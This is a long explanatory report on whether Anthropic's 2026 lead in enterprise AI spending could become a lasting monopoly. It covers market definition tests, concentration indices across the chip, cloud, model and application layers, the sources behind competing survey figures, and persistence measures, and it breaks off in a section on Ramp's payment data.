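# Will One AI Developer's Lead Become a Lasting Monopoly? How to Judge from Data on Market Share, Models, Computing Power and Talent

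## What a lasting monopoly in AI would mean

Large language models are systems trained on large amounts of text to write, answer questions, produce software and carry out tasks on a computer. Businesses and individuals pay to use them. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, build models that perform at or near the best available level. In December 2026, the three that matter most are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini).

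Anthropic currently earns the most from businesses. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that the company receives 55% of what enterprises spend on connecting their own software to a model. Pejic (2026) uses that figure in the opinion article *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* to argue that only Anthropic and Google are still in contention. ChatGPT still leads among consumers, but its margin is shrinking.

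Judging whether a lead like Anthropic's could become a lasting monopoly requires separate evidence for three claims that people often treat as one: that one company leads, that the leader has monopoly power, and that this power will last.

### Leading, having power and keeping it

A company leads a market when it has the largest market share, which is its part of a defined market, measured in a stated unit such as spending or users. It can also lead on quality, and its capability lead is the gap between its best model and the nearest rival model, measured in test points or months of normal progress.

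Monopoly power is the ability to hold prices above the competitive level, or to keep rivals out, for a sustained period. A monopoly is lasting if that power survives new products, new entrants and changes in technology over many years.

An invented example shows how the three claims differ. A developer sells 100 units of model use at the competitive price of $10 each. Serving a unit costs $6, which leaves the company $400 for research and everything else. It has more than half the market, and two rivals share the rest. If it raises its price to $11, it makes $5 per unit and must sell 80 units to make $400 again. If it loses 30 units to the rivals, it makes only $350 and has to reverse the increase, so it leads the market but has no monopoly power.

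If the rivals instead have no spare chips for two years, the developer loses only five units of sales and makes $475, so it has monopoly power. When the rivals then open new data centres, the customers leave and the price drops back to $10, so the monopoly does not last. For it to last, the developer would have to keep its higher price after the new data centres opened and through later generations of models and competitors.

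Figures on revenue and users can therefore show only that a company leads. Evidence of power comes from what happens when the leader raises its price or a rival cuts its own. It is harder to show that the power will last, because that concerns the future. Economists ask whether the market is contestable, meaning that rivals can enter or expand quickly enough to restrain the leader. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the OECD, the economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries, treats contestability as the critical issue for AI, ahead of current market concentration.

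### Chips, cloud, models and applications

The industry has four layers, and each buys from the one beneath it.

| Layer | What it supplies | Companies that matter most, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Specialised processors for training and running models | Nvidia; Google, with its own TPU chips |
| Cloud computing | Data-centre capacity for rent | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; on a smaller scale Oracle, Alibaba and SpaceX |
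| Models | The trained systems themselves | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google; also Meta, SpaceX (Grok) and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek |
| Applications | Finished products for users | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their assistants and coding agents; Microsoft and many other software companies |

The two lower layers provide compute, the computing power that developers use to train models and run them for customers. Both are concentrated. The OECD cites an estimate that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. In cloud computing, Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives Synergy Research Group's figures for a quarter in which businesses spent $168 billion. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in 2026, had 3%. Anthropic had 2% and entered Synergy's top ten for the first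 time.

Competition in AI models extends beyond the three best-known companies. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. It also found that the number of developers offering the best performance available at a given price rose from two to eight over three years. A cheap model of middling quality can be the best at its price, so the eight do not all compete for the most demanding work.

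Meta's case shows that a capable model can fail to bring in customers. In October, the industry newsletter *Patience on AI* reported that Meta's Muse Wonder had joined the frontier alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Patience, 2026). Pejic wrote in December that Meta's models have little market influence. Both can be right because, as Patience points out, Meta has no cloud business or enterprise sales force through which to sell a model.

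Three days after Muse Wonder, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model, which means anyone with suitable hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. Two desktop computers are enough. Patience argues that open-weight models limit what other developers can charge even when few customers adopt them, because every buyer could use a free model instead. If so, a company could receive a very large share of spending but have little power over price.

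The layers also overlap, and Google operates in all four. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, supply it with compute and resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The leading seller of models therefore depends on competitors that could take part of any monopoly profit.

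A question about monopoly in AI needs to specify which layer of the industry it concerns. The OECD expects different dangers in each: in chips, dependence on a few suppliers; in cloud computing, bundling of services; in models, leadership that builds on accumulated learning; and in applications, default settings that steer users. *Who Wins AI?*, by the policy researcher Maximilian Gahntz (2026), works through four possible futures for the market. Unlike model developers, suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four.

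### How a frontier developer earns money

Developers sell subscriptions, metered use and finished products. A subscription gives a person or an employee access for a monthly fee. Metered use goes through an API, the interface that lets a business's software call the developer's model. The developer charges for each token the customer sends and each token the model writes. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word or part of one.

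Coding agents are the most important of the finished products. The user describes a change to some software, and the agent reads the files, edits them, runs tests and tries again until the tests pass. Each step uses tokens, so one request to an agent can use far more of them than a question to a chatbot. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, but a customer who moves from chatbots to agents may still pay more in total. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, and an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called it the biggest catalyst of the company's growth. OpenAI sells a competing agent, Codex.

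The two companies mix these sources differently. OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of whom pay, according to a summary of reports on an investor call by 孙 (2026), *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. Consumers and businesses each bring in about half of its revenue. Its advertising revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year within 200 days of launch. Anthropic sells no advertising and depends much more on a small number of very large accounts. According to Fried, five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000, while business users who do not write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average.

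OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported revenues are not directly comparable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI and about $17 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic includes sales made by its cloud partners, while OpenAI records only its own share in some channels, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. If a customer spends $100 through a cloud marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20, the first method records $100 and the second records $80.

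Even with this difference, Anthropic probably leads on revenue, though by less than the $7 billion gap in the published totals. If half of its third-quarter revenue came through marketplaces, as in the first half of the year, that is about $8.5 billion, and its partners would have to keep more than four-fifths of that to close the gap.

How customers pay also affects how easily they can leave a developer. Fried notes that many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and sign no multiyear commitment, while Anthropic owes its compute suppliers minimum payments for years. Their contracts let these customers leave, but they still face switching costs, meaning the money, time or quality they would lose by changing supplier. Some avoid the problem by multihoming, which means buying from competing suppliers at once.

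### A few firms or one

A market with one large seller and a market with three behave differently, though neither is very competitive. The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), is the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage shares. It is 10,000 when one seller has the whole market and 2,500 when four sellers split it equally.

The index does not show how the sellers behave. A buyer with three suppliers can threaten to switch, unlike a buyer with one, but the three may still keep prices high if none of them expects to gain by undercutting the others. Much also depends on whether customers regard models as interchangeable, as two of Gahntz's four futures show. Both have high capital costs and therefore few developers. In Big AI, models stay distinct and the developers can earn oligopoly profits, the higher profits available to a small group of sellers.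 In Brent Crude AI, one company's tokens are as good as another's, as with oil, and most of the value goes to the owners of infrastructure.

The OECD describes the market for models as highly oligopolistic, but it also finds that prices are falling and that leading positions last only a few months. Even if Pejic is right that the race is between two companies, the result would be a duopoly rather than a monopoly.

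A market with a few AI developers can still become a monopoly. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a crash like those in railroad history could let dominant companies absorb weaker rivals unless regulators act first. Counting today's competitors would not reveal this risk.

### Two predictions

The first prediction is that the current leader is on its way to a lasting monopoly, in which case its advantages should grow. Its capability lead should lengthen with each generation of models, its share should rise in several markets, and customers should stay when it charges more. The mechanism that gets the most attention is automated AI research, which means using AI systems to build better ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies this as the core of Anthropic's business plan and adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this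 fails. The fact that Anthropic warns investors of this suggests it is not sure of a monopoly.

The second prediction is that the lead is temporary and rivals catch up or overtake. They might do so through their own research or through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Recent history offers some support. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) put OpenAI's share of the enterprise market at 50% at the end of 2023 and 25% by mid-2025. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes momentum in the industry passing from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic within months, and reports that some corporate technology teams avoid long commitments for this reason.

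Both predictions agree that one company is ahead today, so we have to look at how the lead changes over time to tell them apart. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion and OpenAI's was about $5.7 billion, an estimate worked back from its reported growth. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose to $11.6 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's $6.7 billion. The ratio was still 1.7 in the third quarter. The lead appeared within three months and then stopped widening, which is closer to the second prediction, although one flat quarter is weak evidence.

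The same few companies could also stay on top for a decade while changing places among themselves. This intermediate outcome would count against a lasting monopoly, whatever its effect on prices.

Eight tests help to tell the predictions apart:

- Choose the market and calculate its concentration, because a large share means little if customers can easily buy something outside the market.
- Check how long earlier leaders stayed in first place.
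- Measure how many months the best model is ahead, and whether that gap is growing.
- Find out who controls compute and the capital to buy more of it, since a rival without either cannot catch up at the frontier.
- Follow where researchers work and move, because they take know-how with them.
- Test whether customers can switch, and whether the leader can raise its prices without losing them.
- Look for evidence that a lead reinforces itself faster than competitors can copy it.
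- Compare the leader with past monopolies, using the tests that courts applied to them.

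## Choosing the market and calculating concentration

A company's market share depends on what the analyst counts as the whole market. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited totals for 2025, and the largest is about 40 times the smallest. The smallest is Menlo Ventures' estimate that US enterprises spent $37 billion on generative AI, and the largest is the research firm Gartner's forecast of $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. A developer with $20 billion in sales would have 54% of Menlo's total and 1.4% of Gartner's.

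Competition authorities avoid this problem by defining the market before they look at any company's share. Then they choose a unit, such as revenue or number of customers, and calculate how concentrated the market is.

### Where the market ends

The usual way to find the boundary is the hypothetical monopolist test. The Justice Department's *Market Definition*, a chapter of the US merger guidelines of 2023, explains the idea. In practice it works like this:

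1. Choose a group of products, such as API access to the best models.
2. Suppose that one company owned the whole group, had no competitors within it and wanted the highest possible profit.
3. Work out whether this company would raise the price of at least one product by a small but lasting amount, often 5%, while all prices outside the group stayed the same.
4. If it would, the group is a market. If it would lose too many buyers, the group is too narrow, so add the closest substitute and start again.

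The profit margin determines how many sales a company can lose before a price rise becomes unprofitable. In the earlier example, a developer sold 100 units at $10 each, and each unit cost $6 to serve. Suppose a single owner of all the frontier models sells on the same terms and raises its price by 5%. It now makes $4.50 on each unit, so it needs to sell about 89 units to make the same $400. It can therefore lose about 11% of its sales, which the guidelines call the critical loss. For a price rise x and a margin m, both as fractions of the old price, the critical loss is x / (x + m).

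The monopolist may also raise the price of only one product. Suppose it raises the price of Claude to $10.50 and Claude loses 20 of its 100 units. Claude now makes $360, $40 less than before. The monopolist also owns GPT and Gemini, which earn $4 a unit, so the price rise is profitable if more than 10 of the 20 lost units move to them. The guidelines call the proportion of lost units that move to the monopolist's other products the recapture rate, and here it has to exceed 50%. If most of the lost customers choose an open-weight model outside the group, the price rise is unprofitable and the group is too narrow.

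Passing the test means that a company would have monopoly power if it owned every product in the group, not that any existing company has such power.

Falling prices make the test harder to apply to AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses AI spending data from business customers of Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, and reports that their average price per million tokens fell by 21% in a single month. When prices are falling, a monopolist could overcharge without raising its price. The guidelines address this by letting authorities compare the monopolist's price with the price they would expect without the monopolist. If competition would cut the price from $10 to $9, a monopolist that still charges $10 has in effect raised it by 11%.

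Conversely, the test makes the market look larger than it is if the leader already charges a monopoly price. A further increase would drive too many buyers away, so the group fails the test. The guidelines therefore allow authorities to start from a more competitive price when they assess a dominant company.

### API access, open-weight models and coding agents

API access to frontier models probably passes the test. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied API use on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers can call hundreds of competing models. They estimated price elasticities just above one, which means a 1% higher price reduces use by slightly more than 1%. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 5% price rise reduces the monopolist's sales by about 5.5%. That is half the critical loss in the example, and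 the rise would be profitable at any margin below about 86%.

These estimates are preliminary and cover the short run, but a lasting price rise gives customers time to adapt their software to another supplier. With a 40% margin, the result would reverse if customers were twice as sensitive to price as estimated.

It is harder to decide whether open-weight models belong in the same market. They cost about 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence, according to Demirer and colleagues. Yet Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models took 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at six times the average price of open ones, which suggests that many buyers don't regard the two as equivalent. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same service, suggests that buyers accept the higher price in work such as programming because the model costs little compared with the time it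 saves. Demand from hobbyists and automated pipelines is much more sensitive to price.

So the market boundary probably varies by task. A 5% price rise is unlikely to push a software team from Claude to an open-weight model, but it could push a company that uses a model to answer routine customer questions. Customer service and support's share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian expects this work to rely on cheaper and faster models. Under the guidelines, a narrow group of products can be a market even when there are significant substitutes outside it, so an analyst can calculate concentration both with and without open-weight models.

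Coding agents show several of the guidelines' practical signs of a separate market, including distinct customers, distinct prices and specialised sellers. Engineering teams are the main buyers, with 72% of the spending in Ramp's department data. Two years ago most companies had no separate budget for AI that writes software (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). Menlo Ventures now estimates that enterprises spend $34 billion on it.

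Free coding agents are the main reason to doubt that coding agents are a separate market. A programmer can download one and connect it through the API to the same model that powers a paid agent. The test holds API prices constant, so a monopolist that raised only the price of coding agents would lose some customers this way. If it lost many, the market should include both coding agents and API access.

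Authorities can also define a market around particular customers if sellers can charge those customers different prices and the customers can't avoid them by buying through someone else. The heaviest users of AI might qualify. Large enterprises often negotiate their own contracts (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*), and in Ramp's data, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic.

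### Who leads depends on the unit

The 55% figure for Anthropic comes from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published in November 2026, which discloses the firm's investment in Anthropic. The figure is based on a survey and a bottom-up analysis of the market. Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers between 8 and 26 September, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that these respondents together control more than $4 billion of AI spending. That is a little over 2% of the $176.8 billion that Menlo estimates for all enterprises, so the total depends heavily on extrapolation.

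Menlo has also changed what it counts. The previous edition (Menlo Ventures, 2025) included spending on model training but left out model serving and AI features inside existing software. The new edition counts only spending on deployment, and its figure for 2025 is $33 billion, compared with $37 billion in the previous edition. Because the 2026 edition recalculates earlier years, growth rates and shares can be compared within it, but not between editions.

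A survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, instead found OpenAI in the lead, with about 56% of large companies' spending on models (Wang, Kahl and Xu, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, 30 January 2026). It covered 100 executives at companies in the Global 2000, which lists the world's largest public companies, all with revenue of at least $500 million. A contractor picked the respondents from its own database rather than at random, and the survey left out AI coding start-ups, which use very large numbers of tokens.

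The months between the two surveys explain only part of the disagreement, because Menlo had already estimated OpenAI's share at 27% for 2025. The choice of companies surveyed probably matters more. Start-ups that build coding products favour Anthropic, while large corporations adopted OpenAI's models early and kept many of them. Each investor's method also happens to favour the company it partly owns, so neither figure should be used alone.

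Ramp counts paying firms instead of dollars. Its data come from card and bill payments by tens of thousands of US businesses. Marshall notes that they miss free AI tools, employees' personal accounts and large enterprises that use other payment providers. The choice of unit matters even within Ramp's data. In September, OpenAI's Astra overtook Anthropic's Fable in spending by model, while Anthropic still had more paying firms.

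VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys people at organisations with 100 or more employees. For the August round, Marshall reports which platform each organisation mainly uses to coordinate its AI agents. The respondents volunteered, and many work at medium-sized companies outside the technology industry. Microsoft led in the spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August, as the sample changed. These quick reversals probably reflect who answered more than changes in the market. In a separate survey of 102 people in September, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), respondents could name several suppliers that their organisations use in production.

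| Source and period | Unit | Leader | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Enterprise spending on API access | Anthropic 55% | OpenAI 31%, Google 9% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Large companies' spending on models | OpenAI about 56% | Anthropic and Google, both gaining |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Ramp's customers that pay the developer | Anthropic 44.8% | OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceX 6.3% |
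| Marshall, August 2026 | Main platform for AI agents | OpenAI 33% | Google 24%, Anthropic 11% |
| VentureBeat, September 2026 | Suppliers in use, cloud and models together | Google 68% | OpenAI 41% |
| Pejic, third quarter of 2026 | Company revenue | Anthropic $17 billion | OpenAI $10 billion |

Revenue covers every customer and comes from the companies' own accounts, but it combines sales in several markets, including consumer subscriptions. It can still be used to check Menlo's market shares. About half of OpenAI's revenue, or about $5 billion for the quarter, comes from businesses. Even if a third of Anthropic's revenue came from consumers, its business revenue would be more than twice OpenAI's. Menlo's shares imply a smaller ratio of 1.8 to 1. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's accounts include its cloud partners' sales and business revenue covers more than API access, but it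 gives no sign that Menlo's stake in Anthropic has inflated the gap.

Spending within a defined market is the most useful unit for judging monopoly power, since it weights each customer by how much it buys. The number of paying firms is a better measure of how widely a product has spread.

### Calculating the index from Menlo's shares

Since the HHI is the sum of squared percentage shares, Menlo's figures work out as follows.

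| Seller | 2025 share | Squared | 2026 share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 1,600 | 55% | 3,025 |
| OpenAI | 27% | 729 | 31% | 961 |
| Google | 21% | 441 | 9% | 81 |
| **These three** | 88% | **2,770** | 95% | **4,067** |
| All others, upper limit | 12% | 144 | 5% | 25 |

Menlo's headline shares leave 5% of the market unassigned in 2026. That 5% adds almost nothing to the index if it is split among many tiny sellers, and 25 points if one company holds all of it. The index is therefore between 4,067 and 4,092 for 2026. The same method gives a range of 2,770 to 2,914 for 2025. Rounding creates more uncertainty than the missing sellers in 2026, because Menlo publishes whole percentages and the three large shares alone could contribute anywhere from about 3,970 to 4,160 points.

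Anthropic caused the increase. Its own squared share rose by 1,425 points and OpenAI's by 232, while Google's fell by 360.

The US authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. In the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, five companies of equal size produce an index of 2,000, and six produce 1,667. The threshold was 1,800 from 1982 until 2010, when the authorities raised it to 2,500. They restored it to 1,800 in 2023. In *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to staff, Federal Trade Commission chairman Ferguson (2025) said that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect. By Menlo's figures, the API market's index was above both thresholds in both years.

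Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index value. This number fell from 3.6 in 2025 to 2.5 in 2026.

The 1,800 threshold has legal consequences only for mergers. In a market above it, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points, though the companies can contest this. A merger of companies with shares of a% and b% adds 2ab points, so Anthropic, with a 55% share, would add more than 100 points by buying any competitor with more than about 0.9% of the market. The presumption does not apply to growth from winning customers, which is how Anthropic's share rose.

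Several objections to Menlo's numbers turn out to make little difference to the index:

- **Open-weight models.** They take 4% of spending. Leaving them out of the market raises the index from 4,067 to about 4,410.
- **Google's bundled products.** Pejic points out that much of Google's enterprise AI comes inside Google Workspace and Google Cloud, where API figures miss it. Adding those sales would lower the index, but never below about 3,250. It reaches that minimum when Google has roughly a third of the market, and beyond that Google's own size pushes it up again.
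- **The rival survey.** The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* gives the shares that Andreessen Horowitz's respondents expected for 2026: 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google. They produce an index of at least 3,457. The two investors disagree about the leader but agree that the market is highly concentrated.

One weakness of the concentration index is that it doesn't show which company leads. Five customers provide a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. If they also accounted for a quarter of its API sales and all moved to OpenAI, Anthropic's share would drop to 41% and OpenAI would lead with 45%. The index would still be about 3,790, so a market can remain highly concentrated while its leader changes.

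For coding agents, Menlo gives only a combined share for Claude Code and Codex, which together take $24.0 billion of the $34.0 billion market, or about 71%. If the two products have equal shares, they contribute about 2,490 points. If one has nearly all of the 71%, it contributes about 4,980. Rojas reports that Anthropic's product is far ahead, which suggests a total in the upper part of that range. The remaining $10.1 billion belongs to independent companies such as Cursor, Cognition and Factory and adds comparatively few points. The market is highly concentrated even if the two leading products have equal shares.

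Wang and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, was still the leading coding product at large companies in January, so Menlo's shares for this market may not describe the biggest companies well.

### Counting models, tokens or dollars

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration along the whole supply chain and finds much lower values for AI models. The index is about 490 when based on the number of frontier models each developer released in 2025, about the same as for 20 developers with equal numbers of models. It is 1,149 when based on each supplier's share of use on OpenRouter on 20 July 2026, where the largest supplier has 19%. Both values are below the 1,800 line, while the value from Menlo's shares is more than twice that line.

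The index based on model counts is low because it gives every model the same weight. Suppose ten developers release one model each, and one of them takes 91% of all spending while the others take 1% each. The index is 1,000 when calculated from the number of models and 8,290 when calculated from spending. The model-based figure reflects how many organisations can build such a model, which is relevant to whether new competitors can enter, while the spending-based figure reflects what customers choose to buy.

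Tokens measure use better than a count of models does, but they give cheap models a large weight. In Menlo's figures, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% to 19% between September 2025 and September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. According to 岳, an open model cost $0.13 per million tokens on average in 2026 and a closed one about $0.70. Multiplying each price by its share of tokens gives 2.5 cents for open models and 56.7 cents for closed ones, which puts open models at 4% of spending. The price difference therefore explains the whole gap between 19% and 4%.

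Open models' share of spending fell even though customers used them much more. 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) reports that the use of open models grew about 22-fold in the year, while their price dropped from $0.45 to $0.13. Spending on them therefore rose more than sixfold, but spending on closed models grew faster. Nearly nine-tenths of the money spent on open models goes to Chinese models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone takes 61%.

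Of the two Chinese reports, 岳 describes the 19% as a share of the tokens that US enterprises use, while 财联社 describes it as a share of the tokens on a platform. The first description fits better with Akimitsu's finding that Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July.

OpenRouter's mix of customers also lowers the index. Nagle and Yue put the service at just under 1% of the market, and Marshall notes that more than half of its use comes from outside the United States and that large enterprises usually buy elsewhere. Its customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to try many models, so their spending is probably more spread out than an average company's.

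Different data can show opposite trends. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, combined OpenRouter prices with other records and found that the index for model services fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. Calculated from Menlo's shares, the index rose by almost 1,300 points in one year. Both results are above 1,800, so the market looks highly concentrated on either set of data, but any claim that concentration is rising should specify the data used.

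Akimitsu also groups the same models by country, which gives a much higher index, about 5,540 for the first part of 2026, because the United States and China produce nearly all frontier models. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. Concentration by country matters to a government worried about depending on foreign suppliers, but it has little bearing on monopoly because developers in the same country compete with each other.

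### Concentration in the other layers

In the markets that AI models depend on, concentration is moderate in cloud computing and extreme in chip supply. The figures below come from Akimitsu, except for the row on enterprise spending. The value for AI chips is a minimum because it includes only the square of the leader's share.

| Market | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by number released | – | about 490 |
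| Model use on OpenRouter | 19% | 1,149 |
| Enterprise spending on API access (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 4,067 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory, used in AI chips | about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI chips | 86% | at least 7,396 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

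The cloud figure uses 2025 data. Synergy's shares for the third quarter of 2026 give a similar result, 1,293 for Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone.

A near-monopoly in chip packaging does not by itself give any model developer an advantage, because they all depend on the same supplier. It would if the supplier refused to serve some of them or if one developer bought most of the output. Akimitsu considers losing supply a greater danger than high prices, because a scarce input such as gallium is only a tiny part of a chip's cost.

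### Common mistakes

Squaring adoption rates does not produce a valid HHI, even if the rates are rescaled to add up to 100%. In Ramp's data, 44.8% of businesses pay Anthropic, 40.6% pay OpenAI and 6.3% pay SpaceX. Only 56.8% pay for any AI, so at least 28.6% must pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Dividing Anthropic's 44.8% by the three developers' total of 91.7% would give it a "share" of 49%, but this counts some firms two or three times. It also treats all customers alike, although the median firm spends about $16 per employee per month and the median firm among the top 1% spends $10,200.

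Some published market shares combine different layers of the industry. VentureBeat's figure of 68% for Google combines Google Cloud with the Gemini models, so a company that runs Claude on Google's cloud counts as a Google customer even though it chose Anthropic's model. Menlo's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take 69% of deployment spending covers finished products as well as API access, so it can't be compared with the three companies' 95% share of the API market. Adding layers together can also count money twice. If a customer pays an independent coding company $100 and that company pays Anthropic $60 of it for tokens, the two sellers' combined revenue is $160, although the customer spent only $100.

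**A higher index does not prove monopoly.** Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, since it also rises when more efficient companies win customers. Anthropic's share could have grown because its coding models were better, because competitors ran short of chips, or because customers found it hard to leave. Only the last would suggest that the lead is becoming permanent, but the index would be the same in all three cases.

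A high index would be stronger evidence if prices stopped falling while the leader kept its share, and if the same company led on spending, number of customers and revenue. By most of the estimates above, Anthropic leads on all three in late 2026. But prices in Ramp's data are still falling quickly, and SpaceX raised its share of Ramp's customers from 4.1% to 6.3% in October.

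## Checking whether past market leaders kept their lead

A concentration index describes a market on a single date, so judging whether a lead lasts requires repeated measurements of the same market in the same unit. OpenAI is the natural case to study because it was first with both businesses and consumers in 2023 and has since lost first place in one market and kept it in the other.

### Two measures of persistence

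The simpler measure is tenure, how long each leader stayed in first place. For the current leader, it gives only a minimum, because that tenure has not ended. Tenure also depends only on the ranking, so a leader whose share drops from 90% to 40% without a rival passing it has the same tenure as one that holds 90% over the same period.

The instability index fills that gap. Add up the absolute changes in all sellers' shares between two dates, then halve the total:

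instability index = ½ × Σ |new share − old share|

Halving avoids counting each percentage point twice, once for the seller that gained it and once for the seller that lost it. The index is 0 when no seller's share changes and 100 when new sellers have taken the entire market.

For example, Menlo's figures for enterprise API spending show that between 2025 and 2026 Anthropic gained 15 percentage points of market share, OpenAI gained 4, Google lost 12 and all other sellers together lost 7. The changes add up to 38, and the index is half that, 19, which means that about a fifth of the market moved between sellers.

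Part of any such figure is sampling noise. Menlo surveyed 495 people in 2025 and nearly 400 in 2026. If each person counted equally, two random samples of those sizes would produce an index of four or five even if the market had not changed. Menlo gives larger companies more weight, which probably adds to the noise. An index of 19 is well above the noise, but an index of 5 would not be evidence that the market had changed.

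The index also doesn't show which developers gained share and which lost it. It would still be 19 if Anthropic had lost 15 points and OpenAI 4 while the others gained, so the analyst has to check this separately.

### Enterprise spending since 2023

Menlo has estimated enterprise market shares every year since 2023. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, quotes the 2024 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. Menlo's report *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) continues the series.

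| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and all others | Instability index since the last annual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 50% | 12% | 38% | – |
| Late 2024 | 34% | 24% | 42% | 16 |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 43% | – |
| November 2025 | 27% | 40% | 33% | 16 |
| September 2026 | 31% | 55% | 14% | 19 |

OpenAI led for at least two years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Its lead over Anthropic shrank from 38 points to 10, and it lost first place between late 2024 and mid-2025. By Menlo's latest survey, Anthropic had led for about 14 months. Its lead over OpenAI grew from 7 points to 13 and then to 24.

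A challenger can also lose most of its gains. Google's share tripled from 7% in 2023 to 21% in 2025, then dropped to 9%.

The dates in the table are less exact than they look, because Menlo Ventures changed its method between editions. In mid-2025, it surveyed 150 technical leaders and reported shares of usage. In a random sample of that size, a share near 30% has a margin of error of about 7 points, as large as Anthropic's lead at the time. Four months later, Tully and colleagues asked respondents how much of their work ran on each model, weighted the answers by company size and compared the result with public financial data. This method estimates spending from survey answers rather than from invoices.

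Menlo also counted different kinds of spending in different editions, so its total for 2024 is $11.5 billion in one and $8.5 billion in the next. These changes in method make small shifts in share unreliable, such as OpenAI's rise from 25% to 27% in late 2025, but they are too small to explain Anthropic's rise from 12% to 55%.

Better models explain part of the early change. According to the passage Willison quotes, some enterprises moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the newer model became the best available. Anthropic then gained a base in coding, where Tully and colleagues estimate that its market share rose from 42% to 54% in the second half of 2025, while OpenAI's stayed at 21%.

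Much of the change in market share happened without customers switching suppliers. In Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey, only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the previous year. Menlo also reports that total deployment spending grew 5.4-fold between 2025 and 2026. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API sales more than doubled in the year its share fell by more than half. In a market growing this fast, a company can take first place by winning most of the new spending, even if the old leader keeps its customers.

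### Paying firms in Ramp's data

By Ramp's count of paying firms, the lead changed almost a year later. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that 34.4% of businesses paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic was ahead. Anthropic's share had quadrupled from roughly 9% in a year, while OpenAI's had barely changed. The delay is probably because heavy users of coding tools switched first, and a few of them can change the ranking by spending long before the ranking by number of firms changes.

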